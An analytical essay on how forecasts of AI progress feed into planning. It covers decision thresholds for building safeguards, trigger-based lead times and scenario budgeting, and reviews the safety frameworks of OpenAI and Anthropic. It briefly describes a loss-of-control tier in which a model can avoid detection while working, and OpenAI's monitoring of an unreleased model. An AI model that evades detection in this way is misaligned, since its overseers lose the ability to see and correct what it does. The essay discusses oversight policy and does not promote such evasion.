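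An AI forecaster can therefore underestimate AI progress when a question describes it in words and overestimate it when given a steeply rising series of numbers. Merrill and colleagues chose most of their real examples because the trend had broken, so the results don't show how often this would happen with AI. Their measles data avoids that selection problem because it covers every usable season from 1928 to 1962. The stronger models' high-end forecasts were closer to the largest outbreaks but too high in ordinary seasons, which were much more common.

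## How forecasts enter strategic planning

A forecast that is too low does harm only if somebody relies on it. An organisation that would act the same way at a probability of 5% as at 50% is not harmed by an error within that range. But if the probability is close to the point where a different action becomes worthwhile, an error of a few percentage points can change the decision.

### A worked decision

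Suppose an AI company plans to release its next model in a year. The model may be capable enough to need a new safeguard, such as a filter that blocks help with biological weapons. The safeguard takes a year to build and costs 2, in whatever unit the company uses. If the model needs the safeguard and the company doesn't have it, the company loses 20. The safeguard would prevent the whole loss, but it is useless if the model doesn't need it.

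If p is the chance of needing the safeguard, the average loss is 20p without it and a fixed 2 with it. Building it is therefore better when p is above 10%.

| Chance of needing the safeguard | Expected cost without it | Cost of building it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 2 | Don't build |
| 10% | 2 | 2 | Either |
| 15% | 3 | 2 | Build |
| 40% | 8 | 2 | Build |

Suppose the right probability, given everything anyone could know today, is 15%, but the company's forecasters say 5%. The company expects going without the safeguard to cost 1, which is less than the safeguard's price of 2, so it doesn't start building. The true expected cost is 3, so with the right forecast the company would have built the safeguard, and the mistake costs it 1 on average. The company can't correct this later, because by the time tests show that the model needs the safeguard, the company no longer has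 the year it needs to build it.

A forecasting error harms a decision only if it puts the forecast on the wrong side of the buyer's threshold for acting. If forecasters said 30% when 40% was right, a company whose threshold for building a safeguard was below 30% would still build it. A buyer with one decision to make should care mainly about accuracy around their own threshold, which an average Brier score doesn't measure.

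The threshold is the cost of the safeguard divided by the loss it would avert, so it changes with the assumptions. If the safeguard averted only half the loss, the threshold would be 20%. If the company could hold the model back until the safeguard was ready, it would lose only the cost of the delay, and with a delay costing 6, the threshold would be 33%.

The 10% threshold is based on the assumption that the money is wasted if the next model doesn't need the safeguard. If a later model almost certainly will need it, waiting a year only delays the expense. At 5% interest, delaying a cost of 2 saves about 0.1, so the threshold falls to 0.1/20, or 0.5%. Much of the work on AI safeguards is probably closer to this case, because models keep improving. But waiting may also make the safeguard cheaper to build or reveal a better design.

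The same arithmetic shows how much a forecast is worth. Suppose the company thinks a careful study is equally likely to give an estimate of 5% or 15%. Its current estimate is 10%, so its expected cost is 2 whether or not it builds the safeguard. If it paid for the study, it would build the safeguard after an estimate of 15%, at a cost of 2, and not after an estimate of 5%, at an expected cost of 1. The average is 1.5, so the study is worth up to 0.5. If the unit is a million dollars, that is $500,000, far more than the $10,000 or so that human superforecasters might charge. But if the study could only give estimates between 15% and 30%, the company would build the safeguard anyway, and the study would be worth nothing for this decision, however accurate it was.

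### Triggers and lead times

An organisation can also postpone the decision and choose in advance an observation that will trigger a response. The trigger has to occur early enough to allow for the lead time, which is how long the response takes.

Suppose that AI systems become dangerous at a time horizon of 100 hours, and the safeguard again takes a year to build. In spring 2026, the median forecast of LEAP's experts implied that time horizons would double every seven months. At that rate, the horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year, so a trigger at 30 hours gives a year's notice. At the doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, so a year's notice requires a trigger at 10 hours. A trigger at 30 hours would give just over six months, and the safeguard would be only half finished when the horizon reached 100 hours.

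A plan based on a trigger still needs a forecast, but an easier one. The organisation only has to estimate how fast AI will advance during the lead time, whereas a plan with fixed dates requires it to predict when the danger will arrive.

Lead times are also a reason not to plan around the median date. In the LEAP survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by the end of 2050. If one happens, the experts gave a 25% chance that it will come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these figures gives an overall chance of roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

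If the chance rises steadily between those dates, it passes 10% in about 2029 and reaches 50% only in the 2040s. A regulator that wants emergency powers before the chance passes 10%, and needs two years to get them, would have to start by about 2027. A regulator that looked only at the 50% date would start about 15 years later.

### Scenarios and budgets

When forecasters disagree widely, a planner may prefer a few scenarios to one probability. One survey asked for some forecasts twice, once assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and once assuming rapid progress. In this survey, a catastrophe meant that more than one in ten people worldwide would die within five years.

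| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

A planner can use these figures without deciding which scenario is more likely, by choosing measures that make sense in both. Reported cybercrime losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the experts' forecast for 2031 is more than double that even with slow progress. A bank is therefore unlikely to regret training more fraud investigators in either scenario.

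Planners need probabilities when a measure is worthwhile in only one scenario. Suppose a government would fund an expensive protective programme only if the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 were above 3%, and that the chance is 5% with rapid AI progress and 1% with slow progress. If these were the only two possibilities, the government should fund the programme once it thought rapid progress more than 50% likely (0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 1% = 3%). Slowing AI down would not necessarily cut the risk from 5% to 1%, because the two scenarios probably differ in other ways.

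A funder can also divide its money. Suppose some grants will be useful only if AI does most AI research by 2030, and others only if it takes longer. If every doubling of spending on either kind adds the same benefit, the best split matches the probabilities, by the same mathematics as the log score. With a 15% chance of the early date, 15% of the budget should go to the first kind of grant.

Errors do less damage here because there is no threshold to fall on the wrong side of. A funder who believed 5% when 15% was right would lose

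> 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.05) + 0.85 × ln(0.85/0.95) ≈ 0.07

which is as bad as wasting about 7% of the whole budget. The same sum gives the expected difference in log score between the two forecasts. For a funder in this position, the log score directly measures how much an accurate forecast is worth.

### OpenAI and the launch of GPT-4

The best evidence that a forecast changed a decision would be a record of what an organisation planned to do above and below a certain probability, the forecast it then received, and the action it took. Organisations seldom publish such records. More often, they report that they obtained a forecast without saying what difference it made.

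OpenAI worried that launching GPT-4 could speed up AI development elsewhere, which it called acceleration risk, so it recruited expert forecasters before the launch in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says OpenAI asked them how changes to the launch's timing, publicity and sales approach would affect concrete signs of acceleration. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, and that a quieter launch than GPT-3's would too.

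OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch, partly because of this worry. It doesn't attribute any of that time to the forecasts, and it reports no further delay. It says recent launches had shown the limits of quiet publicity, particularly when a model has new abilities that are easy to use. The forecasts covered choices OpenAI faced, but its account doesn't show that they changed the launch. Nobody could check the predictions afterwards, because only one version of the launch took place.

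OpenAI called its approach to forecasting acceleration experimental. One clear strength of the approach was that the questions concerned things OpenAI could change, whereas most public AI forecasts are about events that no single buyer controls.

### Forecasting in OpenAI's safety rules

Later in 2023, OpenAI made forecasting part of the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities. OpenAI (2023) promised to forecast how risks would develop "so that we can develop lead times on safety and security measures". Its Preparedness team was responsible for the forecasts. The team also had to send regular reports to an internal Safety Advisory Group and recommend changes that would help the company plan ahead.

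The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), connects expectations about the future to specific actions:

- If a system "appears likely" to cross a danger threshold, OpenAI starts work on safeguards without waiting for a formal finding.
- If forecasts and threat models suggest that a model could pose a severe risk while still in development, OpenAI applies the framework to an unfinished version.
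- If OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach the highest level, Critical, the model needs additional safeguards during development.

The first rule doesn't specify a probability for "likely", which in everyday speech usually means more than 50%. A company with the costs in the worked example should start when the probability reaches 10%, and would often start too late if it waited for 50%.

For AI that speeds up AI research, OpenAI also treats one milestone as advance warning of the next. A model reaches the earlier milestone, High, if its effect compared with 2024 is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach the next, Critical, is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI says it must have made significant progress on the safety and security work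 for Critical by the time it reaches High. How much notice this gives depends on how long it takes to get from High to Critical, which the rule does not estimate.

A real trigger was met in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model meets the Critical threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments.

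It then paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training and testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the extra computing needed for the new monitoring at about 20%.

Test results caused this well-documented change of plan, and OpenAI mentioned no earlier forecast that Astra would get so far. The tests gave OpenAI almost no lead time, though pausing some of the work partly made up for this, since a company that can stop needs less warning. OpenAI prepared further ahead for the High threshold in biology. In June 2025, it set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts. Even then, it described its models as already close to the threshold, and it didn't say that a probability had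 prompted the work.

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in the framework that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical threshold. That prediction came close to failing because, according to Constantin, OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after Astra had approached it.

Outsiders also learn little about OpenAI's expectations from its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The document serves as OpenAI's published framework under California's law on advanced AI and as the public summary of the safety framework it maintains under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It divides cyber, weapons and loss-of-control risks into three tiers each. At the top tier for loss of control, a model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and can avoid detection while it works.

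The summary gives no dates for reaching any of these tiers, though OpenAI's full framework may include estimates. A government could use the tiers to plan its responses, but it would need another source for the lead times. OpenAI promises to record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risks might stop holding, and to consider every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating.

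### Anthropic's retreat from numerical buffers

Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, required tests to show a safety buffer between current models and the next danger threshold. The buffer had to equal a sixfold increase in scale, so it worked as a lead time measured in training resources instead of months.

In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, because it couldn't make confident predictions with its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough estimates instead, and thought that quantitative predictions might become necessary. It replaced the buffer with a requirement for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities. It also extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six. At the pace of late 2026, METR's time horizon more than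 triples in six months, so the longer interval makes forecasting more important.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The version in force since July (Anthropic, 2026) does not explicitly require the company to forecast capabilities. Instead, the company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with extra analyses when a model poses significantly greater risks. Each report must include plans for monitoring the risks over time.

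Expectations about the future still matter in at least two places, including Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic would consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it came to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, probably because of automation. Because the second condition includes expected progress, a forecast could be enough to meet it.

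Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and better algorithms normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, the doubled rate would produce about an 81-fold gain. Anthropic compares progress with two baselines, the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. METR's November 2026 finding that AI might be doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic concerns only the first baseline. Anthropic says it wouldn't consider the threshold crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

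Whether Anthropic has to slow down could also depend on a forecast about its competitors. If it has such a model or will "imminently develop" one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control. The promise doesn't specify how many months count as "soon" or how Anthropic should estimate when a competitor will develop such a model.

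Anthropic defends its looser approach by saying that it can't yet specify the tests that will show whether a threshold has been passed. That is a reasonable objection to fixed test scores, but a less convincing reason to leave out probabilities, which can express that uncertainty. A statement such as "we see a 20% chance of crossing this threshold within a year" would not commit the company to a particular test, and outsiders could eventually judge the accuracy of a series of such forecasts.

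### The effect of Anthropic's training delay

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to pretraining, the long first stage of training, for the company's next model. Research continued during the delay. Amodei also said the company would experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new model for AI research, and he proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

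A day later, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, published estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of AI development. The six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group considers a slight underestimate. The estimates for waiting periods were larger:

| Waiting period before a new model can do AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
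|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

Delaying one training run probably has little effect because researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait. But the waiting period applies to each new model, so the delays add up when better models help build still better ones. The 14-day figures assume that companies follow the rule throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development. The 60–90-day figures assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, an assumption that Lifland calls generous.

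These estimates came too late to influence Anthropic's announcement, but they could affect what the company or a legislature does next. They compare actions a company can choose between. They suggest that a short wait for every model delays dangerous capabilities more than one longer pause in training. Like the forecasts about GPT-4's launch, they can't be tested directly.

The AI Futures Project wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate, and a small estimated effect supports its argument that Anthropic's measures don't go far enough. Lifland reports high uncertainty around the waiting-period figures and links to an example that readers can explore. The six weeks might also be worthwhile for the safety work they allow, which an estimate of the delay to capabilities doesn't measure.

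### Funders, governments and private clients

Open Philanthropy's 2019 commission from Metaculus produced one of the oldest paid sets of AI forecasts, so it is a natural place to look for effects on grants. Prieto's 2023 review for the funder examined only the forecasts' accuracy. Prieto names no grant or strategy that the forecasts changed, and presents the review's conclusions as personal views. Open Philanthropy has kept paying for forecasting, so it evidently sees some value in the work, though it may value better forecasting methods more than any particular forecast.

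There is less evidence from governments. Hürriyet Daily News doesn't report what the British government asked Mantic, what it did with the answers, or how the large American client uses Mantic's scenarios.

The clearest claim that forecasts affect decisions comes from finance. Mantic's co-founder, Toby Shevlane, told the newspaper that some customers use the company's forecasts when they make trades. Mantic has a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because a probability is unusually easy to use in trading, where the market price serves as the threshold for acting. If a contract costs 40 cents and the forecast is 55%, the trader buys, and soon learns the outcome. Few decisions about AI policy have such a ready-made threshold.

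Funders of AI safety work may be the next major users of forecasts. Astral Codex Ten expects them to be much easier to convince than politicians, because many people in AI safety come from the rationalist and effective altruist communities, which already take forecasts seriously. If AI forecasters could predict AI progress well, these funders could quickly use them in grantmaking and policy work. This is still a hope, and it depends on correcting the forecasters' tendency to underestimate AI.

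### Do planners need these numbers?

Telling the Future, written by a forecaster who works with Preseen, suggests that accuracy may no longer be the main problem. Decision-makers struggle to use the probability of a single outcome on its own. They also need to know why the outcome is likely, what would make it more or less likely, and how the alternatives compare. On this view, forecasting has so far been more suited to researchers who study accuracy than to people who have to act.

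In the worked example, the company needs to know whether its own next model will require a particular safeguard within a year. Even an accurate public forecast that AI will cause a major accident by 2050 wouldn't answer that question. It is better to start with the possible actions, work out the probability at which each becomes worthwhile, and only then write the forecasting question. The forecasters' reasons are also useful. If they give a probability of 15% mainly because a new training method might be ready in time, the company can watch for that method and use its arrival as a trigger for action.

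*Telling the Future* suggests that AI forecasters could solve the problem by answering a decision-maker's follow-up questions in detail, which is usually too slow and expensive for human forecasters to do. According to Shevlane, some AI forecasters can already write their own questions and assign probabilities to the answers. That should help buyers explore more options, but it would still be difficult to distinguish what an action causes from what merely accompanies it. Both writers work with companies that sell such systems.

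Managers may also have reasons to avoid a numerical forecast even when it answers the right question. In the worked example, building the safeguard is correct when the forecast is 15%, even though the safeguard will be unnecessary 85% of the time. Over ten independent decisions like this, the company spends 20 and avoids expected losses of 30. But there is about a one-in-five chance (0.85¹⁰) that it needs none of the ten safeguards, and a manager judged only by results would then look wasteful. Recording the forecast and the threshold in advance gives the manager some protection, though it also creates a record of any warnings that someone ignored.

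Distrust can also be justified, because forecasts of AI capabilities have often been too low. A manager could allow for this by acting at a lower forecast probability. Suppose the forecasters say 5%, the manager believes the right probability is either 5% or 15%, and wrongly building and wrongly holding back cost the same on average. The company should then build if the manager thinks 15% is more likely. The forecast is still a useful starting point, but the decision now depends on the manager's opinion of the forecasters.

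Companies have closed internal prediction markets that were more accurate than their own experts, so managers evidently don't keep a forecasting system just because it is accurate.

Critics can also argue that the money would do more good elsewhere, for example in testing AI systems. OpenAI's response to Astra supports this argument, since a few days of tests led to action that years of published forecasts had not. LEAP's fees could reach about $870,000 a year, and none of its published forecasts has a documented effect on a decision. Some spending on forecasters is probably unnecessary, because Prieto found no relation between the accuracy of the forecasts on a question and the number of people who answered it, which ranged from about 25 to 100.

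The cost objection is weaker for AI forecasters, which can answer a question for a few dollars, and for decisions with large stakes. If one forecast has a real chance of changing a choice worth millions, a panel can pay for itself even if most of its forecasts don't affect any decision. Tests can't fully replace forecasts because they only measure existing models, and a company that needs a year to build a safeguard has to decide whether to build it before there is a model to test.
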